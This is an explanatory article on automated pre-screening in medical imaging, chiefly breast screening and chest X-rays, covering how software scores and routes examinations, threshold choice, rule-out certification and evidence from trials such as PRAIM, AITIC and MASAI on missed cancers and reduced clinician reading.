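# Opaque pre-screening by medical AI and the loss of clinician oversight

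## How automated pre-screening works and where clinicians check it

In medical imaging, pre-screening means that software analyses an examination, such as a scan, a retinal photograph or a tissue slide, before any clinician does. The result determines how, when or whether a clinician reads the examination. Pre-screening is attractive because most examinations in a screening programme are normal, each one takes a specialist's time, and many countries are short of specialists.

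Clinicians catch one another's mistakes because more than one of them sees the same case. A checkpoint is a point in the workflow where a clinician sees the case and can change the result. Pre-screening can remove a checkpoint, or keep it but make it less useful by giving the clinician an opaque result, one whose basis the clinician cannot inspect.

Automated pre-screening and clinicians' checks on it are easiest to observe in breast screening. The programmes examine large numbers of women without symptoms, very few of whom have cancer, and have written rules about who reads which images.

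### One examination without software

A mammographer takes four X-ray images, two of each breast, and writes down any lump or other symptom the woman mentions. In England, the NHS Breast Screening Programme requires double reading, which provides two checkpoints. Two qualified readers each read the examination and enter an opinion in the national computer system, which also alerts them to recorded symptoms. The readers should have earlier mammograms at hand for comparison.

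The second reader's independence from the first varies. The English system offers a "blind reading" option that hides the first opinion from the second reader, though according to the programme's guidance, the accompanying paperwork may reveal it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography software on past examinations from five NHS services, and the second reader had worked blind at only one of them.

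When the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where an experienced third reader or a small panel decides. Three of the five services arbitrated only disagreements, while the other two reviewed every case that either reader wanted to recall. Norway uses a broader criterion. Its readers score each breast from 1 to 5, and a consensus meeting discusses every examination that either reader scored 2 or higher. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that in 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to consensus, 3.2% led to a recall and 0.63% led to a cancer diagnosis. A recalled woman goes to an assessment clinic for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, and clinicians there can still dismiss the suspicion of cancer.

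Arbitration and the clinic protect against false alarms but do very little for a cancer that neither reader noticed, because such a case never reaches them. According to NHS guidance, an arbitrator cannot increase the sensitivity of screen reading, only reduce unnecessary recalls. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which covers 401,682 women in England, the recall rate at first screens was 9.57% for the first reader and 7.52% after arbitration. Only the two reads protect against a missed cancer. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' audit template, *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, the second read increases the number of cancers found by about 10%. In the United States, where one reader is the norm, a single read is the only protection.

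These reads are also short. The Norwegian median was 25 seconds.

### The same examination with software

Kelly and colleagues also ran the Google software as a silent trial, in which it processed live cases at 12 London screening sites without affecting anyone's care. The software typically finished its read 17.7 minutes after the screen, while the first human read came after about two days. A programme therefore has to choose what to do with the software's result until a clinician reads the case.

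The intermediate steps are clearest in PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the study in detail. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, uses neural networks trained on more than two million images. They score each image, combine those scores with the woman's earlier mammograms where these exist, and output one number per examination between 0 (least suspicious) and 1 (most suspicious). A threshold turns the number into a label. One model, tuned for high sensitivity, labels roughly 60% of examinations "normal". Another, tuned for high specificity, flags the most suspicious 1.5% for what the company calls a safety net. The rest get no label.

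In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every examination, including those the software tagged "normal", and each could choose whether to use the viewer that displayed the software's results. The viewer's worklist showed the "normal" tag before the radiologist opened the images. The safety net, by contrast, could raise an alert and outline the suspicious region only after the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

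So both checkpoints remained, but they had changed somewhat. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds for those without a label. The shorter time may be a sensible saving of effort, or it may be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result over contrary evidence or to overlook what the machine did not flag. We cannot tell which from reading times alone.

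Other programmes route cases differently with much the same kind of score. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Kelly and colleagues designed their system to replace the human second reader except in cases the software cannot process, such as those of women with breast implants. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an arrangement in which the software only adds a check. Two radiologists read every examination without seeing the software's result, and a score of 10 sends the case to the consensus meeting regardless of their readings. Rule-out goes furthest, with software reporting an examination as normal and no clinician reading it. At least one mammography product now holds European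 certification for this use.

### Measuring accuracy at a chosen threshold

Suppose that software sorts 10,000 screening examinations and that 70 of the women have cancer. This prevalence of 0.7% is realistic. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, reports 0.64% to 0.71% in studies that count only the cancers found at screening, and 0.71% to 1.22% in studies that also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Suppose too that the software sends 95% of the cancers for reading and clears 60% of the women without cancer. The assumed 60% is close to the share that the German software tagged as normal. The counts are averages over many such batches, so some include half a cancer.

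| Software's label | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs reading | 66.5 | 3,972 | 4,038.5 |
| Normal | 3.5 | 5,958 | 5,961.5 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the software labels "needs reading" (66.5 of 70, or 95%). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it labels "normal" (5,958 of 9,930, or 60%). The positive predictive value is the share of examinations labelled "needs reading" that show a cancer (1.6%). The negative predictive value is the share of examinations labelled "normal" that are free of cancer (99.94%).

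The negative predictive value can be misleading when reported alone. Because 99.3% of the women in this population have no cancer, software that cleared examinations at random would have a negative predictive value of 99.3%. The useful comparison is between the 3.5 cancers among the examinations cleared here and the roughly 42 expected if the same number were cleared at random.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the chosen threshold, called the operating point, as well as on the model. Lowering the threshold sends more examinations to clinicians and reduces software misses, which are examinations with disease that the software classed as normal or low risk. Raising it does the reverse. Kelly and colleagues had to change their threshold mid-trial. They had set it using data from about 2016, and in live use in 2023 the software flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one London service, where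 first readers recalled 3.8%. The software's rate fell to 6.7% after they made the threshold stricter without changing the model, though the mix of women also differed between the two periods.

Sensitivity depends just as heavily on which cancers are counted. The Google software had a sensitivity of 54.1% for all cancers found within 39 months of the screen, compared with 43.7% for the human first readers. When only cancers found by the screening round itself were counted, the same software at the same threshold had a sensitivity of 91.3%. Both figures for the software are correct, but the 39-month count includes tumours that surfaced years later, some of which nobody could have seen on the original images. A quoted sensitivity of 95% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the follow-up period used to calculate it.

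### Marking, grading, reordering and reporting alone

Regulators classify this software by what it does with its result. The oldest kind, computer-aided detection (CADe), marks a region of the image for the radiologist to look at. It does not assess how suspicious the region is, according to Vara's account of its own products. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) also grades the suspicion. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* leaves diagnosis and patient management to the device's clinical user.

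Triage and notification software (CADt) reorders the reading queue and alerts clinicians to images that may be urgent. Under the US definition, as reproduced by FindLaw, the device does not point to a location in the image, does not remove cases from the queue, and runs in parallel with the standard of care. All the usual clinician checks remain, and only the waiting time changes. Autonomous software, by contrast, reports the case in place of a radiologist.

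A single product can fit several of these categories at once. The German product graded suspicion, marked regions and sorted the worklist. Eisemann and colleagues then used their data to model what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. This required no new AI model, only a different rule for where the tagged examinations go. A change in routing can therefore turn a reading aid into a rule-out tool, even when the images and scores stay the same.

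Professional bodies often give the reassurance that radiologists can overrule AI, but this helps only if a radiologist opens the case. In *ESR Essentials*, for example, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) set out the European Society of Breast Imaging's position that AI tools are an optional aid and that the radiologist may always overrule their findings.

### Four things that can be hidden

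People who call medical AI a black box usually mean that its reasoning is opaque. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes training opacity, where experts cannot explain how the training data produced the model's parameters, from inference opacity, where they cannot explain why a given input leads to a given output. A radiologist who sees a "normal" tag faces inference opacity because the tag comes with no explanation of what in the image produced it.

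One fair objection is that human experts are opaque too, since a radiologist who recognises a tumour at a glance often cannot say how. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* discusses this argument from the education researchers Bearman and Ajjawi, who conclude that clinicians should learn to work with opacity and stop trying to see how the system reaches its results. The article accepts that human expertise is opaque but rejects their conclusion for diagnosis, partly because human experts can be questioned and held accountable. That reply seems right as far as it goes. A clinician can phone a colleague and ask for another look at the left breast, and the colleague has to answer for the report.

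The threshold can be hidden even from a clinician who understands the model well. Transpara, a widely studied mammography product, computes a continuous score, and *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the software converts it to a ten-step scale with about a tenth of examinations on each step. Steps 1 to 7 count as low risk. The vendor also sets cut-offs on the continuous score. According to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the vendor expects 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the low band (scores up to 42), 4 in the intermediate band and 167 in the elevated band. A reader who sees only the word "low" does not know that it means about one cancer in 4,000 examinations, and cannot tell a score of 5 from a score of 41. Researchers can also lack the exact scores. In *Performance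 of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, the score was unavailable for any lesion in the low band, so the investigators entered zero.

A clinician may also not know that software has sorted the case. According to *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Transpara by default shows marks only on examinations of intermediate or high risk. If a workstation displays nothing else, an image without marks could mean that the software found little or that it never ran. In PRAIM, a radiologist using the ordinary viewer did not see the software's result, though a colleague using the other viewer could. Hiding the result can be deliberate and useful, since a reader who has not seen it cannot rely on it. It becomes harmful when the screening programme has already acted on the result, for instance by dropping the second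 reader, and the remaining reader believes that someone else will look.

Finally, clinicians may never see the cases that the software clears. In the software-supported group of PRAIM, radiologists sent 8,032 examinations to consensus despite the "normal" tag. Those examinations led to 1,905 recalls, 82 biopsies and 20 cancer diagnoses. Under rule-out, nobody would have opened them or read an explanation tool's output, and the 20 cancers would have stayed unknown until they caused symptoms or showed up at a later screen.

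### Counting the misses that remain

How much a lost checkpoint costs depends on how many software misses there are and on how many of them a clinician would have found. The share that a clinician in the same workflow finds is the catch rate. For any batch of examinations:

misses that remain = examinations × prevalence × (1 − software sensitivity) × (1 − catch rate)

In 10,000 examinations with a cancer prevalence of 0.7%, there are 70 cancers, and software with 95% sensitivity misses 3.5 of them. If clinicians read the cleared examinations attentively and catch 60% of those misses, 1.4 remain. If they rush or trust the software's tag and catch only 20%, 2.8 remain, which in this example is closer to the 3.5 that remain when nobody reads the examinations than to the 1.4 that remain after attentive reading.

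The catch rate is the hardest term to estimate. It can't be taken from the clinician's ordinary sensitivity, because the cancers that software misses are not a random sample. If they are the faint ones, clinicians will tend to miss them too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* offers weak evidence that software and clinicians miss different kinds of cancer. Of 95 cancers, the software missed 8, of which 7 were masses. At least one human first reader missed 15, of which 4 were asymmetries or areas of increased density, a type the software never missed. Such differences help clinicians catch what the software misses, but eight software misses are a very small sample.

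PRAIM reports how many cancers radiologists found in examinations tagged normal, but not how many were present. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations in the group with software support, and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group. Cancers that everybody missed will be found only between screening rounds, as interval cancers, or at the next round. The lower yield in the supported group, 1.3 against 2.3 per 10,000, might mean that the tag led radiologists to catch a smaller share of the cancers present. However, radiologists chose which examinations to read in which viewer, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

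The formula counts only misses, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether software does more good than harm. Clinicians also miss cancers. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with software, the new arrangement missed 40 cancers that two humans had found, and found 231 that two humans had missed. The formula counts losses like the 40 but leaves out gains like the 231. It also leaves out false alarms. The software alone would have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader.

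Clinicians who check the software's results can also dismiss a cancer it has correctly flagged. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases under their usual procedure. They overturned many of the software's mistaken recalls, but also some correct ones, in women whose cancers were found later, either between screens or at the next round.

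## Examinations reported as normal without a clinician

Rule-out, which vendors also call autonomous triage, removes clinicians from part of the caseload. The software scores each examination. If the score is below a threshold, the software reports the examination as normal and the patient receives that result. Otherwise, radiologists read the examination, with or without the software's marks on the screen.

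Consensus meetings and assessment clinics see only the cases that a reader passes on, so a cleared examination reaches neither. The catch rate for cleared examinations is therefore zero, and the formula for misses loses its last term:

misses that remain = examinations × prevalence × (1 − software sensitivity)

In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the 3.5 cancers that the software missed all stay missed, and only a better model or a different threshold can reduce that number.

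The programme also loses anything a reader would have known beyond what the images show, such as a lump the woman mentioned to the mammographer. It needs another way to act on that information, for example a rule that sends every woman with a recorded symptom to a radiologist regardless of her score.

### Choosing the threshold

A programme can decide how many misses it will accept, then measure how much reading that saves. Researchers at Herlev and Gentofte Hospital in Copenhagen did this with a commercial tool and chest X-rays from 1,961 patients. Lead author Louis Lind Plesner told the Radiological Society of North America that such tools miss very few abnormal X-rays, but that nobody had known which threshold was appropriate. According to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*, the tool's specificity ranged from 24.5% to 52.7%, depending on the threshold.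 The team also asked whether the software's mistakes were worse than radiologists'. Sensitivity does not measure this, because it counts an overlooked tumour the same as an overlooked minor finding.

The alternative is to start by choosing what share of examinations to leave unread. In 2020, Dembrower and colleagues simulated this with past Swedish mammograms from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. They counted how many cancers would be missed if radiologists skipped the lowest-scoring 60%, 70% or 80%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*. They concluded, according to the review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, that software alone could handle many of the women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected. A simulation on old images can show that a threshold is plausible, but not that it will hold for next year's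 patients and equipment.

The share of examinations cleared at a given threshold varies between sites. Clearing steps 1 to 7 of Transpara's ten-step scale should leave about 70% of examinations unread, but when investigators in Córdoba did this, the share was 63.6%. Oxipit, the Lithuanian company that developed the chest X-ray product ChestLink, begins each installation by running the software on the customer's past X-rays and reports to estimate what share it could clear with high certainty at that site.

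The average risk among cleared examinations is a poor guide to where to set the threshold. Suppose one cleared examination in 2,000 contains a cancer. The rate might be one in 10,000 among the lowest-scoring examinations and one in 400 among those just under the threshold. A small change in the threshold affects only the second group, so the programme needs to know whether reading those examinations is a good use of a radiologist's time.

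### Products that may report alone

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 to check retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It is used in primary care without a clinician interpreting the result, and breast-imaging companies still cite it as the precedent for their own products.

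Retinal screening in general practice is only partly comparable to breast screening. A general practice does not usually have an eye specialist to read retinal photographs, so the software may add an examination that patients would otherwise have to travel for. In a breast screening programme, two radiologists already read the images, and rule-out removes both from the examinations that the software classes as normal.

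Oxipit's ChestLink followed in March 2022, when it received a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. MedImaging International (2022) described it as the first fully autonomous imaging product to have one, and reported Oxipit's estimate that it might automate 15% to 40% of daily chest X-ray reporting. ChestLink is still on the market, and Sectra, a Swedish imaging IT company that completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, says it will develop the product further (Sectra, 2026).

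ChestLink's known users apply it mostly to healthy people. Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania, which takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year, uses it for preventive checks on employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports. At another Lithuanian clinic, Šeškinės Poliklinika, the software clears about 80% of occupational health X-rays, according to a case study by Oxipit. The examining physician can then proceed without waiting for a radiologist.

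The same case study mentions that reimbursement rules still require radiologists to sign off on all reports. A signature provides oversight only if the radiologist opens the image before signing and the clinic can still call the patient back. Otherwise, the record shows a human check that did not take place.

Breast screening had no such product until 2 September 2026, when Vara (2026) announced a CE certificate for rule-out. Like ChestLink's, it is a Class IIb certificate under the EU Medical Device Regulation. It lets the software report examinations without a radiologist if the software classifies them as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read every other examination. It covers organised screening but not diagnostic work or women with symptoms. Vara attributes the certification largely to a monitoring system that returns a site to full radiologist reading if performance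 moves outside set limits.

The certificate does not require any programme to use rule-out, and national guidelines may prohibit it. In Germany, where Vara has most of its customers, a binding guideline governs the screening programme. Eisemann and colleagues describe two radiologists reading each examination independently under this guideline. The certificate alone therefore would not allow a German site to drop those reads. Vara says that programmes will not adopt rule-out immediately and are not meant to.

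The evidence is also less direct than the announcement suggests. Vara cites PRAIM, in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with software support and 5.7 without. The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested double reading with software support. Eisemann and colleagues only modelled rule-out. Vara has not named the notified body, the independent organisation that assessed the product for certification.

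### The Córdoba trial

The most direct evidence on rule-out in breast screening comes from AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports its results for 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. The investigators assessed each woman's examination in two ways. In one, two radiologists read it independently without software. In the other, the AI software Transpara scored it first. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without being read, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's support.

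OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the underlying counts.

| | Standard double reading | Rule-out, with supported double reading of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Individual readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
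| Cancers that only this strategy found | 24 | 54 |

Reading workload fell by 63.6%, and cancer detection rose by 15.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.6% to 24.4%. Recalls rose by 14.8%, with a confidence interval of 9.0% to 20.6%. Before the trial, the investigators had set a noninferiority margin of 5%, the largest relative worsening they would accept. The whole interval for recalls is above that margin, so the strategy did not achieve noninferiority on recall. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, says that it did, but according to the trial's abstract, it did not.

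About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy. The rule-out strategy recalled roughly 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, so the extra recalls were no less likely to find cancer than the usual ones. It found 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not invaded surrounding tissue and some of which would never have harmed the woman, compared with 10.1% more invasive cancers.

### The eleven cancers nobody would have read

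The standard strategy found 24 cancers that the rule-out strategy missed. Of these, 11 were in the 19,917 examinations that the software had cleared, according to OncoDaily. That is about one cancer per 1,800 cleared examinations. Radiologists missed the other 13 despite reading those examinations with software support.

The vendor, ScreenPoint Medical, presents this number less carefully. Its *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara to 54 missed without it, but the 11 include only cancers in unread examinations, while the 54 include every cancer that the standard strategy missed. The like-for-like comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the rule-out strategy.

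Nine of the 11 known misses were in women who had digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays. The software cleared about 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations and 10,800 ordinary digital mammograms, so there was about one known miss per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations and one per 5,400 cleared digital mammograms. These counts of misses are small, but the difference is large enough that a programme using tomosynthesis should not rely on the overall rate. Under the strategy as a whole, cancer detection stayed roughly level with tomosynthesis and rose by 1.6 per 1,000 with digital mammography.

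The 11 cancers are known only because the trial was paired. Radiologists in the standard arm read every examination, including those the software had cleared, so when they recalled a woman and a biopsy found cancer, the investigators could look up her software score. In routine use, nobody would have read the cleared examinations. The cancers would have been found later, as interval cancers or at the next screen two years later, among others that no radiologist could have seen at the time. A programme could count these late cancers, but it would not know how many a radiologist would have caught unless it had clinicians read a sample of the cleared cases.

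Even the paired count of 11 is a minimum, because it excludes any cancer that both the software and the two radiologists missed. The trial also could not compare interval cancers between the strategies, since every woman was screened with both.

### What the unread examinations would have cost to read

The 30 extra cancers came from the 11,384 examinations that radiologists read with software support. Rule-out can't find a cancer, since it only leaves examinations unread. A programme could give radiologists software support on every examination, keep the gains and perhaps find some of the 11 cancers as well. AITIC did not test this third strategy.

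Compared with that third strategy, rule-out detected at most 11 fewer of the cancers known from the trial and saved 39,834 readings. That is one cancer per 3,600 readings, whereas standard double reading found one per 316. At the Norwegian median of 25 seconds a reading, 3,600 readings take about 25 hours, not counting the consensus meetings and false alarms they would generate. Whether finding one more cancer justifies that time depends on what else the radiologist would do with it. In a department where women wait weeks for a biopsy, 25 hours could well be too much.

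The 11 cancers were also hard to see. ScreenPoint Medical reports that only one of the two standard readers had noticed anything in 91% of them, which must be 10 of the 11. Rule-out lowers the detection rate for these cancers to zero, but that rate was already well below 100%, since a single attentive reader would have found only about six of them on average.

Transpara is not certified for rule-out in Europe or cleared for it in the United States, as ScreenPoint Medical states in a disclaimer beneath its account of the trial. Vara's software is certified for rule-out, but the company cites a study of something else. The results of Transpara's prospective rule-out trial in Córdoba do not automatically apply to Vara's software, which has its own model, threshold and misses.

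### Chest X-rays in five NHS hospitals

Hospital chest X-rays are a harder test, because many of the patients are ill. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial of Annalise CXR Enterprise, a commercial product, at five NHS hospital sites. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 adult chest X-rays as normal and the rest as abnormal. Its sensitivity was 97%, but its specificity was 35%, so it flagged as abnormal about two in three of the X-rays that radiologists had called normal.

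Two of the trial's figures seem to conflict because they use different definitions of an error and different denominators. The negative predictive value was 94%, which means that 6% of the X-rays the software cleared were abnormal. The reported rate of clinically significant misses was 0.05%.

The 94% is the share of X-rays cleared by the software whose radiologists' reports were also labelled normal. A language-processing program had sorted the reports into normal and abnormal. Both the software and the report label classed the X-ray as normal in 18.5% of all cases, or about 11,670. The remaining 6% of the 12,422 cleared X-rays, about 750, had reports labelled abnormal.

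Experts then reviewed the disagreements, set aside 412 in which the language program had mislabelled the report, and judged 31 of the rest to be clinically significant misses. Most of the missed findings were subtle or overlapped with other structures. If all 412 labelling errors were among the 750, about 310 cleared X-rays showed an abnormality that the experts did not consider clinically significant.

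| What counts as an error | Number | Share of the 12,422 cleared | Share of all 63,083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report labelled abnormal | about 750 | 6% | 1.2% |
| The same, without labelling errors | about 340 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Clinically significant miss | 31 | 0.25% | 0.05% |

The 0.05% figure is the 31 misses divided by all 63,083 X-rays. But 50,661 of those went to a radiologist, so the software could not have wrongly cleared them. Among the X-rays it did clear, the miss rate was 0.25%, or one in 400. That is the rate a patient would want to know if only software had read her X-ray and found it normal. The 0.05% figure helps a hospital estimate how many misses to expect from its total workload, but it understates the miss rate fivefold for patients like her.

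Neither percentage is exact. With only 31 events, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about one in 280 to one in 590 because of chance alone. The comparison also started from radiologists' reports, so an abnormality that both the radiologist and the software missed would not have come up for review.

The benefit was also smaller than in breast screening. The software cleared 20% of the X-rays, compared with 64% of the mammography examinations in Córdoba. Nearly half of the NHS X-rays had reports labelled abnormal, so there were fewer normal X-rays to clear, and the software recognised only about a third of the normal ones.

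### The pooled chest X-ray evidence

Other chest X-ray studies give better results on average. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, combined 11 studies and estimated a sensitivity of 97.8% (confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). They estimated a specificity of 94.8%, but the confidence interval of 53.0% to 99.7% is too wide to plan a service around. They rated five of the studies as having a high risk of bias and the certainty of the evidence as low, but still conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice.

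That conclusion depends heavily on one Moscow study, also led by Vasilev, which is the only large study in the review done under real working conditions. The software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 preventive chest X-rays and missed 290 abnormal ones, about one in 1,100 of those it cleared. According to the review, it also flagged 260,058 X-rays correctly and raised no false alarms. The absence of false alarms is hard to believe and may reflect how the study defined an abnormal X-ray. The review's introduction gives the usual share of abnormal chest X-rays as 1% to 20%, but the Moscow figures imply 45%.

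An Indian study in the same review is an extreme example of how a high negative predictive value can make software look more accurate than it is. The software cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays, and 99.9% of those it cleared were normal. But only 0.3% of all the X-rays were abnormal, and the software missed a third of these (1,011 of 3,033).

The share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal can vary with the population, even for the same product. In a Danish hospital study with 1,529 patients, which AuntMinnie also describes, ChestLink cleared 130 X-rays, of which 10 (8%) showed some abnormality. In a Finnish primary care study of 9,579 X-rays, a summary of the results by the vendor, Oxipit, implies that about 10 of some 1,700 cleared X-rays (0.6%) were abnormal. Oxipit reports a sensitivity of 99.8% for the Finnish study, compared with 99.1% in the Danish one. ChestLink therefore missed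 over four times as large a share of the abnormal X-rays in the Danish study (0.9% versus 0.2%), and abnormal X-rays were also more common there.

The review wrongly lists 28.0% of the Danish study's X-rays as cleared. That figure is the specificity, and the 130 cleared X-rays were 8.5% of the total. A hospital that relied on the 28% figure would overestimate its saving in workload.

### Whether the saving justifies the misses

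The argument for rule-out begins with staffing. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) cites rising workloads, a shortage of physicians and pressure on healthcare budgets. According to Vara, about 97% of mammograms are normal. Patients can be harmed when an examination waits too long for a radiologist, as well as when no radiologist reads it. In a Singapore hospital study that Vasilev and colleagues include, the software's result was available on average 819 minutes (nearly 14 hours) before the radiologist's approved report. In the Moscow study, rule-out cut costs by 43.7%.

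Supporters also point out that radiologists miss many abnormalities. In the Danish study, the original clinical reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal chest X-rays, and the software flagged 99.1%. In another hospital dataset that Vasilev and colleagues include, the figures were 48% for radiologists and 98% for software. These comparisons are less damning than they appear, because the software achieved its higher sensitivity by raising more false alarms. In the second dataset its specificity was 38%, compared with 96% for the radiologists, which means it flagged most of the normal X-rays as abnormal.

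Setting rule-out software to accept more false alarms is reasonable, because a false alarm only sends the X-ray to a radiologist. But the radiologists reading those X-rays are the same ones who missed so much before. Their misses are a good reason to show them what the software found, but a weaker reason to stop them reading the X-rays it reports as normal, unless the time saved improves their other reading. Vasilev and colleagues suggest that it might, since long runs of normal images may lead readers to stop searching too early. None of the trials described here tested that effect separately from software support.

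The main objection is that rule-out changes who is harmed as well as how many. In Córdoba, the rule-out strategy missed 24 cancers that radiologists found under standard reading, while standard reading missed 54 in other women. A programme can reasonably accept missing the 24 if more women benefit, just as it accepts other imperfect tests. That is harder to accept when supported reading of every examination might have helped both groups. Allegretto reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues themselves call for more work on the safety and legal implications of leaving examinations unread, and on how the software performs in tomosynthesis.

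Software errors are also more likely to cluster. A tired radiologist misses cancers only in the scans she reads, and a second reader may find them, but a faulty software update could affect every site that installs it. Vara says that more than half of Germany's organised breast screening runs on its software. Vasilev and colleagues propose having two independent products analyse each X-ray and resolving any disagreement in the patient's favour. They estimate that this would still save 40.4% of costs and expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors. The second product would help with a fault peculiar to the first, but expecting it to eliminate these errors is too optimistic, because two products trained on similar images may well miss the same faint nodule.

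Researchers with good results from software have been cautious about leaving examinations unread by a radiologist. Jessie Gommers, a researcher on the Swedish MASAI trial, told HealthDay that its results do not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every examination. Storey and colleagues suggest that hospitals could give a lower reporting priority to the chest X-rays their software cleared, nearly a fifth of the total. Those patients would wait longer, but a radiologist would still read each image.

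## Fewer readers and reordered queues

Software can weaken a clinician's check without removing it. A screening programme can send examinations that the software scores low to one reader instead of two. A hospital can let software move suspicious scans to the front of the queue, which delays the others. A clinician still opens every examination in both cases, but she may be the only reader, or she may open it late.

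### One reader for low-risk mammograms

The best evidence on dropping the second reader comes from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial. The image archive randomly assigned each completed mammogram to standard double reading or to Transpara-supported reading. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure and its results for the first 80,033 women. Readers saw the score in the worklist and again on the image monitor. They read each examination first without the software's marks and then, if the score was 8 or more, with them. They were instructed to recall women whose examinations scored in the highest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience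 could read alone.

| Score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | 208 | 14 |

The examinations with two readers made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers found. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in this group, including those at consensus meetings, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the comparison group.

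The catch rate gives a rough estimate of the second reader's contribution. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the software missed 3.5 cancers. If each reader independently catches 60% of such misses, two readers together catch 84% and leave 0.6 of a cancer undetected, while one reader leaves 1.4. The real difference is probably smaller because readers are not independent, and a cancer that is hard for one to see is often hard for the other. It was probably smaller still in MASAI, where the second reader could see the first reader's assessment. A programme whose readers can't see each other's assessments loses more by removing one.

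### Interval cancers and sensitivity

MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which would rise if single reading missed more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports this rate for all but 19 of the trial's 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without.

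The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, so the new procedure narrowly met their criterion for noninferiority. The trial did not establish the 12% reduction in later diagnoses that ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* attributes to the software. With the group sizes given in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women, a difference that chance could easily produce.

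Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers count as misses, so sensitivity rises if fewer of them appear or if screening finds more cancers. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. That rise alone would have lifted sensitivity to about 78%, which is roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

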